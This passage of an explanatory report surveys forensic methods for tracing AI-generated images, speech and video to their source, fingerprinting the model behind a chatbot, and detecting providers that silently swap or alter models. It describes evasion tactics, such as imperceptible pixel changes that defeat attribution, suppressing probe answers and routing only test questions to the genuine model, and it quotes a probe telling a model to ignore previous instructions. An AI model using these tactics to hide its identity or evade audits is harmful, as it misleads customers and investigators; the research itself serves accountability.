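Several rounds of processing lower SpCon's AUC much more than one does. When Wang and colleagues shrank images to three-quarters of their width and height, the AUC was 0.999, and when they applied JPEG compression at quality 75, it was 0.98. When they shrank the images and then compressed them, it fell to 0.77. Over three sequences of three operations each, it averaged 0.64, not far above chance. They did not test screenshots, but taking a screenshot often changes an image's size, and posting it usually compresses it. The 0.77 is therefore probably a better guide to a reposted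 screenshot than the results for single operations.

Someone can also remove the traces on purpose. An attacker who had SpCon's fitted reference data could reduce the method's AUC from nearly 1 to 0.31 by changing each colour value by at most one step out of 255, which nobody would notice. An AUC below 0.5 means that the generator's own images looked less like its work than other images did. When attackers had only public information, the AUC stayed above 0.94 even with changes of up to eight steps. An investigator who uses such a method therefore has good reason to keep the reference data secret.

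### Synthetic speech

Many text-to-speech systems also have two parts. An acoustic model turns text into a description of how the sound should change over time, and a vocoder turns that description into audio. Two products may share one part and differ in the other. *STOPA* (2025) is a collection of synthetic speech that systematically varies the acoustic model and the vocoder, so that researchers can study what each contributes to the traces.

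New speech generators appear so often that a classifier with a fixed list of them soon goes out of date. For this reason, *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes* (2025) calls such closed-set methods unsuitable for real cases. One alternative is verification, in which the investigator compares a recording with samples from a single suspect system to judge whether they share a source. The investigator can add a new suspect system by collecting samples from it, without retraining.

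In one of the best recent results, *Anchoring the Unknown* (2026) trained a network to place recordings from the same source close together and recordings from different sources far apart. On MLAAD, a public collection of synthetic speech, the network identified the source of 99.76% of recordings in a closed set. With the threshold set to accept 95% of recordings from known sources, it wrongly accepted 2.04% of those from unknown sources, which is much better than the open-set results for text. However, the study groups systems with related architectures, so a correct answer may identify the type of system but not the specific product.

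### Video

Video from commercial services is harder to trace, and the investigator may not know which model a service runs. TokenRhythm Technologies (2026), in *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs*, bought 520 clips from ten models through OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests to AI developers. Such an intermediary could save money by secretly using a cheaper model than the customer ordered.

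The easiest clue is the format in which a service delivers its files. In TokenRhythm's sample, Kling 3.0 Standard delivered silent video at 1920 × 1080 pixels and 24 frames per second, while Wan 3.0 delivered video with sound at 1280 × 720 and 30 frames per second. A classifier that used only such properties and compression statistics identified which of six models had made a clip 83.9% of the time. After TokenRhythm converted all the clips to one format, classification from the remaining statistics was 45.3% accurate, compared with 17% for guessing. An intermediary can make the same conversion, and many video platforms do so routinely.

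TokenRhythm also trained classifiers on the pictures themselves, after converting every clip to the same format. The median AUC was 0.93 for pairs of models from different companies and 0.77 for pairs of price tiers within one version of a model. Wan 3.0 and the more expensive Wan 3.0 Prime were almost indistinguishable. The best F1 score for choosing among six models was 0.61. Attempts to recognise clips from unlisted models reached an AUC of at most 0.62, so open-set answers for video currently deserve little trust.

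The Wan result has three possible explanations. The two tiers may produce very similar video, they may run the same model, or the intermediary may have supplied one in place of the other. TokenRhythm can't distinguish between these explanations because the labels on the clips came from the intermediary. The same problem affects any study that collects its reference samples from a commercial service.

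Only three of the ten models, all versions of Seedance sold by BytePlus, came with a signature from the developer that confirmed the exact tier. The signatures were valid on all 187 clips that TokenRhythm examined. Such a signature is far stronger evidence than a visual match, but in a small test, converting the files or moving the video into a new file removed it every time.

### What a match identifies

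A match from SpCon identifies a VAE, which several models may share. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Large use the same VAE, and SpCon could barely tell their images apart (an AUC of 0.55). Public model libraries contain many models fine-tuned or distilled from a few popular ones, often with the VAE unchanged, and a match with such a VAE fits every model that uses it.

Identifying the specific model within a family requires examining the backbone. *DNA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) first uses the VAE to identify the model family or to reject the image as coming from none of the listed families. It then adds noise to the compressed image and has each model in the family predict how to undo it. The true source tends to make smaller errors because the image is typical of its own output. The two steps together gave the right answer 89.1% of the time on 30,000 images, which included the output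 of 24 models in six families, photos, and images from unlisted generators.

This second step requires the full weights of every candidate, and it can only attribute an image to one of the listed models in the family. If someone privately fine-tuned a Stable Diffusion model and left its VAE unchanged, the first step would probably assign the image to the right family, but the second would then attribute it to a model that didn't make it.

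Even a match with a model's exact weights does not show which deployment of the model produced a file. When Yu and colleagues trained two GANs with the same architecture, photos and starting weights, their classifier did no better than chance at telling the two models' images apart. Images from two websites that run the same downloaded model should be equally hard to distinguish by their pixels. An image file's format or metadata may still indicate which website it came from, if nobody has converted the file since.

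## Can questioning a live system reveal the model behind it?

An investigator who can send messages to a suspect system can choose questions that different models answer differently. In tests, a handful of such questions has often been enough to pick the right model from a few dozen candidates. Accuracy falls when a long system prompt shapes the answers, or when the true model may not be among the candidates. Ordinary conversation can also suggest that two accounts share hidden instructions, even if the investigator doesn't know what those instructions are.

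### Why not just ask?

A language model answers "Which model are you?" as it answers anything else, by continuing the text it has received. The name it gives comes from the system prompt or from patterns learned in training, rather than from a lookup, and either source can be wrong.

The system prompt is the easiest place to give a model a false name. In *TRAP*, Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) told GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo that they were Claude, made by Anthropic, and both models adopted the new identity.

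Training can also unintentionally lead a model to misidentify itself, because some developers fine-tune their models on the outputs of other models. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found that OpenChat 3.5 identified itself as ChatGPT and Phi-3-mini as GPT-4. Only one of the 42 models they tested gave its exact version.

Newer models still make this mistake. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) hid questions about the model's identity in stories, puzzles and pictures, and pressed models that avoided answering. Across 16 models, the share of conversations in which the model plainly gave a false identity ranged from 0% to 82%. This share fell from 61% to 11% between two releases of Moonshot's Kimi, and from 74% to 14% between two releases of Alibaba's Qwen. Krishna and Jain chose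 trick questions because they expected models to handle direct ones, so these figures probably overstate the problem in normal use.

A model that claims to be another company's model isn't necessarily a resold copy of it. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, found that 7 of 27 models were confused about their identity. Their outputs were distributed clearly differently from those of the models they claimed to be, and the researchers concluded that the confused models were hallucinating. This is good evidence against simple reselling, but it doesn't rule out training on the other model's outputs, which is how Gubri and colleagues explain most such errors.

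Asking a system which model it is can still help identify it when the answer is wrong, if the answer is consistent. Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4, but the larger Phi-3-medium correctly identified itself as Phi, so the question helps to tell them apart. An investigator should compare the answer with those that known models give to the same question, instead of trusting it.

### Choosing probes

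According to Pasquini and colleagues, a good probe should get different answers from different models but similar answers from the same model, whatever its system prompt and sampling settings. "What is the capital of France?" is a poor probe because nearly every model gives the same answer.

They collected about 50 promising probes and searched for a set that worked well together. The final eight include a request for bomb-making instructions, a question about the model's data cutoff date, a greeting in three languages, and a demand to ignore all previous instructions and say who created the model. The bomb request works because developers train models to refuse it, and the wording of the refusal varies between models but rarely changes with the system prompt.

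LLMmap converts each question and answer into numbers with an embedding model. A small neural network takes all eight pairs together and predicts the model version. Pasquini and colleagues trained it on simulated applications, 75 for each of 42 model versions, with varied system prompts and temperatures. Some of the applications also used document retrieval or prompts for step-by-step reasoning. On applications with system prompts and settings not seen in training, LLMmap identified the correct version 95.3% of the time. With only the first three questions, its accuracy was about 90%.

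A second version of LLMmap stores an average profile for each model and picks the closest, so an investigator can add a model without retraining the network. It correctly identified models added this way 81.2% of the time. However, it always picks one of the stored models, even when none of them is correct.

*AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) later tested LLMmap on newer models and many longer system prompts taken from real services, and LLMmap did much worse. It picked the right candidate out of 27 in 36.6% of cases when its reference answers were collected under one general system prompt, and reached 57.4% when they came from many system prompts and there were only 12 candidates. The 95% figure therefore depends heavily on how closely the reference conditions match those of the suspect service.

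### A probe built for one model

Gubri and colleagues designed probes that make one particular model give a prearranged answer. They start with a request for a random string of, say, four digits. They then add apparent gibberish, which software adjusts over 1,500 steps until the model reliably gives the prearranged answer, such as 4713. Other models should still answer more or less at random.

The gibberish must not contain clues to the answer. In one trial, it contained "forty", "seven" and "XIII", and an unrelated model consistently answered 4713. The full method therefore excludes digits and 445 words associated with numbers.

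Longer target numbers produce fewer false matches but are harder to obtain. For Llama-2-7B-chat, a three-digit target gave a true positive rate of 99.3% and a false positive rate of 0.83% from a single question. With four digits the rates were 95.2% and 0.2%, and with five digits they were 76.8% and 0.001%. At temperatures below 1, the four-digit probes still worked at least 81% of the time, but some system prompts made them unreliable.

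TRAP also needs the weights of the model it is looking for, because it uses them to adjust the gibberish. A developer searching for a stolen copy of its own model has those weights, but an outside investigator has them only for open-weight models. The service can also filter out gibberish before it reaches the model.

### Counting one-word answers

Asking a model the same simple question repeatedly can identify it without any gibberish. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for random items such as a number, colour, animal or city. When asked 30 times for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max always answered 42. Claude Sonnet 5's answers concentrated on 47 and Llama 3.3's on 53, while GPT-4o's were spread over 42, 37 and 57.

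Suppose two models have these long-run frequencies:

| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 60% | 30% |
| 37 | 30% | 30% |
| 57 | 10% | 40% |

Bruckner measures the distance between two such lists with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The first step is to average the lists, which gives *m* = (45%, 30%, 25%). The distance is then

½ Σ *a* log₂(*a*/*m*) + ½ Σ *b* log₂(*b*/*m*),

where *a* and *b* are the two models' frequencies for each answer. It is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no answers in common. For A and B, it is about 0.11.

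Suppose a service runs model A and the investigator asks for ten numbers. The expected result is six 42s, three 37s and one 57. By chance, the service might return four 42s, three 37s and three 57s, which is a distance of 0.05 from A's long-run frequencies but only 0.01 from B's, so the investigator would wrongly pick B. Model A gives three or more 57s in about 7% of batches of ten, and model B gives two or fewer in about 17%. In 300 answers, A would give 57 about 30 times and B about 120 times, so chance would almost never lead the investigator to the wrong model.

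Bruckner asked ten kinds of question in each of four languages, for a total of 40 questions. To test whether the method could verify a claimed identity, he split each model's answers into two halves and compared each half with the other and with halves from other models. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common.

| Different questions | One-word answers from the suspect | Equal error rate |
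|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

A 7.3% error rate may be low enough to check one claim, such as a reseller's statement that it is running Llama 3.3, but it is less useful for searching through many models. An investigator who compared a service with 164 wrong models at that threshold would get about 12 false matches.

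The method can still raise useful suspicions. Writer, an AI company, markets Palmyra X5 as its own model, but its answers were about as close to those of an open-weight Qwen model as two batches of answers from the same model usually are to each other. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding and doesn't accuse the company of anything.

These error rates all come from answers at temperature 1 under one fixed system prompt, so they don't cover changes to either. A customer who connects directly to a model can usually set both, but someone using a chatbot on a website can't. The system prompt can greatly affect a model's answers. Gubri and colleagues found that Llama-2-13B-chat always gave 4529 as its "random" four digits under its default system prompt, but 8273 under a marketing prompt and 2341 under a Shakespearean one.

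### Adapting the questions to the service

AdaptPrint deals with hidden system prompts by using the service's answers as part of the test. An auxiliary language model first writes a question that suits the service, such as a product comparison for a shopping assistant. The question should be hard enough that different models answer it differently, but have one natural line of explanation so that the same model answers consistently. A request for a romantic poem would allow too much variation.

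AdaptPrint then compares the service with each candidate in three ways:

- The candidate answers the same question.
- The candidate receives the beginning of the service's answer and continues it, and AdaptPrint compares the continuation with what the service actually wrote.
- The service and the candidate both answer a follow-up question about the service's first answer.

The second comparison helps because a long passage of the service's own text influences what comes next more than a short question does. The passage brings the candidate closer to the conditions that produced the service's text, even if the investigator doesn't know the system prompt. AdaptPrint scores each pair of texts for similarity in meaning and for shared sequences of words, and adds up the scores.

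For each starting question, AdaptPrint sends two messages to the service and five to each candidate model. Li, Zhang and Meng tested it on 12 models under 18 system prompts, with 27 candidates to choose from. With one starting question, it picked the right model 56–66% of the time, depending on the question. With three starting questions (six messages to the service), it picked the right model 80.6% of the time and ranked it in the top five 92.1% of the time. For every system prompt, it identified at least 8 of the 12 models. In a smaller test, it remained effective at six sampling settings, with temperatures from 0 to 0.9.

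Most of AdaptPrint's errors on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 occurred because the model's long answers lowered the score for shared wording. Scoring shared wording differently raised the model's result to 13 out of 18, but applying that rule to every model cut overall accuracy to 32.4%.

AdaptPrint can also return "none of these" if the best candidate doesn't beat the runner-up by a chosen margin. A larger margin rejects more unlisted models but also more correct matches. An unlisted model that closely resembles just one candidate could still be mistaken for that candidate.

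### Watching how answers change

In *SetPrint*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) examine how typing errors in a question change a model's answers. They use four short coding prompts and make four misspelt versions of each by swapping neighbouring letters. The investigator collects ten answers to each original and misspelt prompt, or 200 from each model.

SetPrint uses an embedding model to turn the ten answers to each prompt into vectors, averages them, and calculates how each misspelling shifts the average. It then subtracts the shift that all the misspellings have in common and checks whether what remains points in the same direction for the suspect and the reference model. The method only works if each misspelling is matched with its counterpart. When Han and colleagues shuffled all the pairings, the AUC fell to 0.49, no better than chance.

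Han and colleagues tested SetPrint on LeaFBench, which has 13 source models and 149 targets. The targets include fine-tuned and quantised versions, models with different sampling settings, and unrelated models. The task is to determine whether a target derives from a given source, which is broader than determining whether the two are the same model. SetPrint achieved an AUC of 0.776 and found 40.3% of true relationships at a 1% false positive rate. ZeroPrint, an earlier method that also changes the questions, found 32–37%. REEF, which examines a model's internals, found 63.4%. Han and colleagues combine all types of target in one score, so it is unclear how robust SetPrint is to a changed system prompt or temperature.

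### Ordinary conversation

In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) used only ordinary conversation, because a scammer who reads the chat might notice probes such as a string of gibberish or a hundred requests for a random number. A "detective" language model chatted with target systems about 70 topics, such as booking a flight or persuading a friend to join a gym. The targets ran six base models under 40 system prompts, and the chats produced 240,000 transcripts.

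White and colleagues trained a simple classifier on words, characters, punctuation and sentence lengths. After a few turns of conversation, it identified the base model 98% of the time, and it distinguished two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss with 95% accuracy. The classifier only had to choose among six known models. The researchers don't report using different system prompts for training and testing in this result, so accuracy may be lower with an unfamiliar prompt.

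Identifying the system prompt was harder. With two known prompts to choose between, average accuracy ranged from 78% to 97%, depending on the base model. With 20 known prompts, accuracy was 63% for the best base model and only about 20% for three of the six. Guessing would give 5%. The classifier also needs about 1,000 labelled conversations for each combination of model and prompt, which an investigator can't collect for a scammer's secret prompt.

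White and colleagues avoid this problem by asking only whether two conversations came from the same system, meaning the same base model with the same system prompt. They trained a neural network to read the target's messages from two conversations together and score how likely the conversations are to share a source. The training conversations used 15 system prompts, and the test conversations used five others. Both conversations in each test pair had the same topic and base model, so the network couldn't succeed by recognising either.

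For a single pair of conversations under these unseen system prompts, the AUC was 0.768. Combining evidence from several pairs raised it to about 0.82 with five conversations per system and 0.943 with 50. The network also worked on base models absent from its training, with an AUC of 0.75 for a single pair.

In a test on GPT-4.1 nano, rewriting every message with another model reduced the single-pair AUC by 0.10, but using ten pairs brought it back to 0.94. White and colleagues suggest that the network relies more on content than on style. This is plausible because a system prompt affects what a chatbot tries to do as well as how it writes.

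### Linking separate scams

Two accounts that message different victims, one on WhatsApp and the other on Bluesky, could use the same system prompt even if their names, photos and phone numbers have nothing in common. An investigator could pose as a victim, collect several conversations with each account, and use the network to score the pairs. Accounts with high scores would be worth investigating together, even if nobody had identified the model or seen the prompt.

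White and colleagues tried this on conversations with suspected scammers, which other researchers had collected using software that posed as a victim. The AUC was 0.96 for deciding whether two conversations involved the same scammer. But many scammers repeated scripted messages, and the AUC fell to 0.81 when White and colleagues removed the messages that appeared in both conversations. Those repeated messages would be useful to an investigator, but the lower figure better measures what the network adds. Nobody knows which of these scammers were using AI, so the network may have recognised human habits in some cases.

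The method also worked on five airlines' customer-service chatbots. After White and colleagues hid the airlines' names and destinations and removed the opening messages, the AUC was 0.867. Combining evidence raised it to 0.927. Airline chatbots differ in their services and policies as well as their prompts, which probably makes them easier to separate than two romance scams.

A match between two accounts doesn't necessarily mean that the same gang runs both. KT Smart Translation's chatbot, for example, is part of a commercial product. If the seller writes the system prompt, unrelated customers could look like one operation. The match would then lead back to the seller, which may be useful. One gang could also use several prompts and look like several operations.

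False links also accumulate quickly. A collection of 1,000 conversations contains 499,500 pairs, so even a 1% false positive rate could produce nearly 5,000 false links. White and colleagues report conflicting detection and false positive rates. With 50 conversations per system, they found 76% of true matches at a 7% false positive rate in one analysis, and 96% at 5% in another. Until someone resolves that difference, a high score is better used as a lead than as proof of a connection.

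### Routing, filters and missing models

Some services send different requests to different models, for instance to save money on easy questions. If two models each supply half of a service's random numbers, the combined frequencies may match neither model's. AdaptPrint assumes that one model answers throughout a test. The two messages it sends for each question are on the same topic, so a service that routes by topic would probably send both to the same model, but Li, Zhang and Meng didn't test this.

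Retrieved documents and tools can also hide behaviour that would identify a model. A service may copy much of its answer from a company manual or use a program to generate a random number. LLMmap's simulated applications and two of AdaptPrint's 18 test prompts included retrieval, so their results partly reflect this difficulty.

Safety filters are a particular problem for probes that look suspicious or are unrelated to the service. In Li, Zhang and Meng's test, a filter for irrelevant questions flagged 133 of 144 attempts to use LLMmap's probes, but only 3 of AdaptPrint's 54 starting questions. A refusal from the model itself can help identify it, but a standard message from a separate filter reveals little about the model.

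An operator who knows the probes can do more to hide the model by suppressing its answers to them. Pasquini and colleagues found that suppressing answers to two types of probe cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, but switching to other types restored most of it. Thirty everyday requests, such as summarising a paragraph, gave about 90% accuracy, and an operator can't block those without making the service useless.

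For one-word tests, Bruckner excluded models that always use hidden reasoning before they answer, because their answers depend on that reasoning as well as on their immediate preferences.

Most of these methods also need a reliable reference model, which may be hard to find because the same model can behave differently at different providers. In 10 of 34 comparisons between two providers that claimed to offer the same model, Bruckner found larger differences than those between some distinct models. Such differences may come from quantisation, an update or a substituted model. A reference from the wrong provider could therefore lead a tester to conclude wrongly that an honest service is misreporting its model.

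If the developer has withdrawn a model, the investigator needs answers that someone saved earlier. Bruckner's method can use saved answers because its questions are fixed, and he has published the raw answers from all 165 models. AdaptPrint can't use such an archive, because each candidate must respond to text that the suspect service has just written. White and colleagues' method for linking conversations needs no reference model, and it can compare saved transcripts after both systems have gone offline.

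## Is the system being tested the same one that was running before?

An investigator may not get to test a service until weeks after an incident. By then the provider may have updated, compressed, replaced or withdrawn the model. Statistical tests can detect many of these changes for less than a dollar, but they need a baseline, which for a commercial model is usually a set of responses that someone saved before the change. Even when a test finds no difference, the model may have changed.

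Identifying the model family isn't enough to show that the system is the same one, because the old and new models often belong to the same family. Methods such as LLMmap also ignore small differences by design, which helps them recognise a model under many conditions but makes them poor at detecting updates.

### Silent updates

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model offered by one provider, for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the probabilities that the service reported for the most likely tokens. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. That is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, or roughly a 7% chance of a change in any given month.

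Of the four providers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) later found changes more often, using a method that doesn't need these probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, they monitored a different set of 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral 3 14B.

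### Comparing two sets of answers

A two-sample test compares answers collected before and after a possible change, using the same prompts and settings both times. Its null hypothesis is that nothing has changed. If *P* is the earlier distribution of answers *y* to a prompt *x*, and *Q* is the later one, the null hypothesis is

*P*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(*y* | *x*) for every prompt *x* in the test.

One way to measure the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It compares how similar the answers are within each sample with how similar they are across the two samples. A function called a kernel, *k*, scores the similarity of any two answers. If *a* and *a*′ are two earlier answers, *b* and *b*′ are two later ones, and E means the average over all such pairs, then

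MMD² = E[*k*(*a*, *a*′)] + E[*k*(*b*, *b*′)] − 2E[*k*(*a*, *b*)].

Suppose a model used to answer "heads" 70% of the time and "tails" 30%, and now gives each answer 50% of the time. The simplest kernel, the identity kernel, is 1 if two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. Two earlier answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and two later answers match with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. An earlier and a later answer match with probability 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50. The squared discrepancy is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08.

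With this kernel, the formula equals the sum of the squared differences in frequency, here 0.2² + 0.2². *AgentProv* (2026) uses this shortcut to compare how often two services choose each of several tools.

Real samples differ a little by chance even if nothing has changed. A permutation test estimates how large a difference chance would produce:

1. Calculate the discrepancy between the two real samples.
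2. Mix all the answers together, shuffle them, and deal them into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Calculate the discrepancy between these groups.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times, say 1,000. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a discrepancy at least as large as the real one.

If the investigator has ten answers from each period, split 7 to 3 and 5 to 5, the p-value is about 0.65, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 100 answers from each, split 70 to 30 and 50 to 50, the p-value is about 0.006. Researchers commonly reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, which limits false positives to about 5% of cases where nothing changed. A test's power is the share of real changes of a given kind that it detects.

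### Model Equality Testing

The identity kernel is of little use for long answers, because a model rarely writes the same paragraph twice. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024; ICLR 2025) used a kernel that counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. For example, "the cat sat" and "the dog sat" match at two of three positions. The kernel is crude, since adding one word at the start of a sentence can remove every match, but it needed fewer samples than the alternatives tested in the paper.

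They tested it on five Llama and Mistral models, using 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles as prompts and up to 50 tokens of each continuation. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised or watermarked versions of the models. It was much weaker at detecting a reduction from 32-bit to 16-bit precision, which is a very slight change. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it detected every swap between different models except some within the Llama family. For example, it distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 70B only 75% of the time.

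In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints at which nine companies offered Llama models. They compared each endpoint with the weights that Meta had published, at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and flagged it only if it differed from both. The test flagged 11 of the 31. Perplexity's endpoints all failed, and those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI all passed. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI.)

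The answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. However, Perplexity's answers seemed less varied than the original's, which different sampling settings could explain. The test can't distinguish different settings from a different model, and the results apply only to the services tested at that time.

### Comparing methods of detecting substitution

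*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to detect when a provider secretly substitutes a cheaper model. It concentrates on quantised versions of the advertised model, which are hard to detect because they behave much like the original.

| Method | What Cai and colleagues found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | About 50% accuracy at separating original from quantised models, the same as guessing | Detects different models, but not compression |
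| Asking the model | Under 5% success on questions about size or quantisation | A system prompt can supply a false identity |
| Model Equality Testing | Power below 20% for small quantised models | Mixing in genuine answers hides the change |
| Benchmark scores | Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a knowledge test, and its quantised version 77.8% | Ordinary variation can hide the difference |
| Exact match at temperature 0 | No exact matches between commercial services and local copies on 100 prompts | Hardware and software change the output |
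| Token probabilities | The strongest signal available from software | Needs the original weights, and many services don't report probabilities |
| Trusted hardware | Can confirm which model is running | The provider has to install it |

Gao and colleagues' 77.4% is a median that also covers larger models and watermarked ones, which may explain why it is higher than the low power for Model Equality Testing described here. An investigator should therefore measure a test's power on the kind of change that matters in the case, instead of relying on a published average.

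### Newer audits

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined 24 endpoints from three unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 to a different model from the one advertised. One reseller's "GPT-4o mini" looked more like Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues also set up six endpoints of their own, so they knew which model each was running. On these, Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 4.7% of samples from the advertised model and missed 18.7% of substitutions.

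*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies models by asking about obscure numerical facts at the edge of their knowledge. A model often gives the same answer to such a question every time, even when the answer is wrong, while other models answer differently. In a controlled test, the method detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 trials where the model was the one claimed. It then flagged 7 of 28 resellers' endpoints. One audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, not counting the initial work of choosing questions.

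The cheapest of these tests, at less than five cents per audit, uses multiple-choice questions. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, stored 1,000 answers to each of five questions from 16 current models. To audit a service, they asked each question 50 times and compared the answer frequencies with the stored ones. For the four models they studied most closely, the verdict was right more than 99.5% of the time when a service either ran the advertised model or replaced it completely.

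The test also reacts to changed settings. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit after large changes to its instructions, although it was still the same model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits after each minor change, such as a short neutral system prompt. A failed audit therefore shows that the service behaves differently, but the cause may be changed instructions or settings rather than a different model.

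### Mixtures of models

A provider can make a change much harder to detect by applying it to only some requests. In the heads-or-tails example, suppose the service sends 10% of requests to the new model and the rest to the old one. Its answers split 68 to 32 instead of 70 to 30, and the squared discrepancy falls from 0.08 to 0.0008. The investigator then needs roughly 100 times as many answers to detect the change.

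In Cai and colleagues' experiments with 70-billion-parameter Llama models, Model Equality Testing flagged a service only about 5% of the time when a fifth of its answers came from a quantised version. That is no more often than it would flag one that used only the original model.

Newer methods do better against some mixtures. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, the company that tested video services, describes a method that looks for individual answers the advertised model would be unlikely to write. The method first adjusts for differences that affect all the answers, such as temperature, then counts those that still look unusual. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. For each of 26 endpoints that served the advertised model, it raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits. But when Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's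 own platform was substituted for Qwen3.8-27B under ordinary user settings, the method detected none of the 10% substitutions and only 7% of the 25% ones. This gap is serious because a provider might well substitute the previous release. The method also needs the advertised model's weights.

Miao and colleagues can estimate how much of a provider's traffic goes to a second model. In simulations where the true share was half, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 250 requests and 3 with 1,000. The estimate assumes that the provider sends the same share of every kind of request to the second model. A provider that recognises the test questions could violate this assumption by sending only those questions to the genuine model. Fang and colleagues try to prevent this by using ordinary-looking questions that an auditor can generate privately and replace.

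### Changes outside the tested inputs

A test covers only the prompts it uses, so a narrow test can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash at three resellers. LLMmap identified the right model at all three, and Model Equality Testing found no difference on competition mathematics. But accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% at the resellers, compared with 84% at Google's official service. The researchers couldn't establish why.

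Some updates affect answers on unrelated subjects. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code and could still detect the change from its continuations of Wikipedia articles. But a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger, could leave those continuations almost unchanged, as could a system prompt that adds a rule about one financial product. The investigator should therefore test the system with prompts similar to those in the incident, as well as a standard set.

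### Harmless differences

A test can also have the opposite problem of detecting changes nobody cares about, such as slight shifts in probability caused by different hardware, software or numerical precision. In one of the 37 changes that Chauvin and colleagues found in their hourly monitoring, the names of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. They suspected a superficial change to the software that converts tokens to text.

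One solution is to collect reference answers under a range of acceptable settings and flag a service only if its answers fit none of them. This makes the test less sensitive. When TokenRhythm adjusted Model Equality Testing this way, the test detected no 10% substitutions with 200 requests.

Which changes to a system count as harmless depends on the investigation. A customer checking whether a provider has switched to a cheaper model may want to ignore a new system prompt. An investigator asking why a chatbot gave dangerous advice shouldn't ignore it, because the new instructions may be the cause.

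### No detected difference is not proof of identity

A high p-value may only mean that the sample was too small. With ten answers from each period, a real change from 70/30 to 50/50 gave a p-value of 0.65. Fang and colleagues' method reports "same" in such cases, but they define "same" to mean that the discrepancies did not exceed the reference model's normal variation.

An equivalence test is better suited to showing that two systems are alike. The investigator first chooses the largest acceptable difference, then needs enough evidence to reject the null hypothesis that the real difference is at least that large. A small sample then leads to no conclusion, rather than to the conclusion that the systems are alike. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) applies this idea to measures such as MMD. The result still applies only to the prompts in the test, and two systems can be equivalent in this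 sense without having the same weights.

### Why an earlier sample matters

For an open-weight model, an investigator can run the published weights and compare their output with the service's answers, as Gao and colleagues did. This shows whether the service matches the published model today, but not whether it did on the day of the incident. For a closed model, the only reference may be the developer's own service, which may also have changed.

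B3IT, the method Chauvin and colleagues used on the 53 endpoints, collects its initial sample in advance for less than a cent per endpoint. It looks for short prompts to which a model at temperature 0 sometimes gives one first token and sometimes another. The two tokens are almost exactly tied, so even a slight change to the weights usually makes the model give the same one every time. The initial sample has 50 answers to each of five such prompts, and each later check needs only three answers per prompt. On models with small, deliberate alterations, B3IT had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.61 for Model Equality Testing at the same cost.

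Samples taken before and after an incident may not show which model was running during it. Suppose an investigator has one sample from 1 June and another from 10 July, and the incident happened on 15 June. If the samples differ, the provider may have changed the model before or after the incident. If they match, the provider may still have changed the model after 1 June and reversed the change before 10 July.

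Deployed systems sometimes change temporarily. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with altered system prompts on three occasions, which the company blamed on rogue employees or a bad update. The same year, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone found the cause. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Daily samples would narrow the uncertainty about when a system changed to about a day, though they could miss a fault that affects only some requests.

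### Signed records of the model version

A record made at the time of each response would avoid most of this guesswork. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise outside investigators to preserve transcripts, timestamps and the version name that the service reports. They advise anyone who holds the weights to hash and sign them. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one weight changes the code. A digital signature shows who issued the record and that nobody has altered it since.

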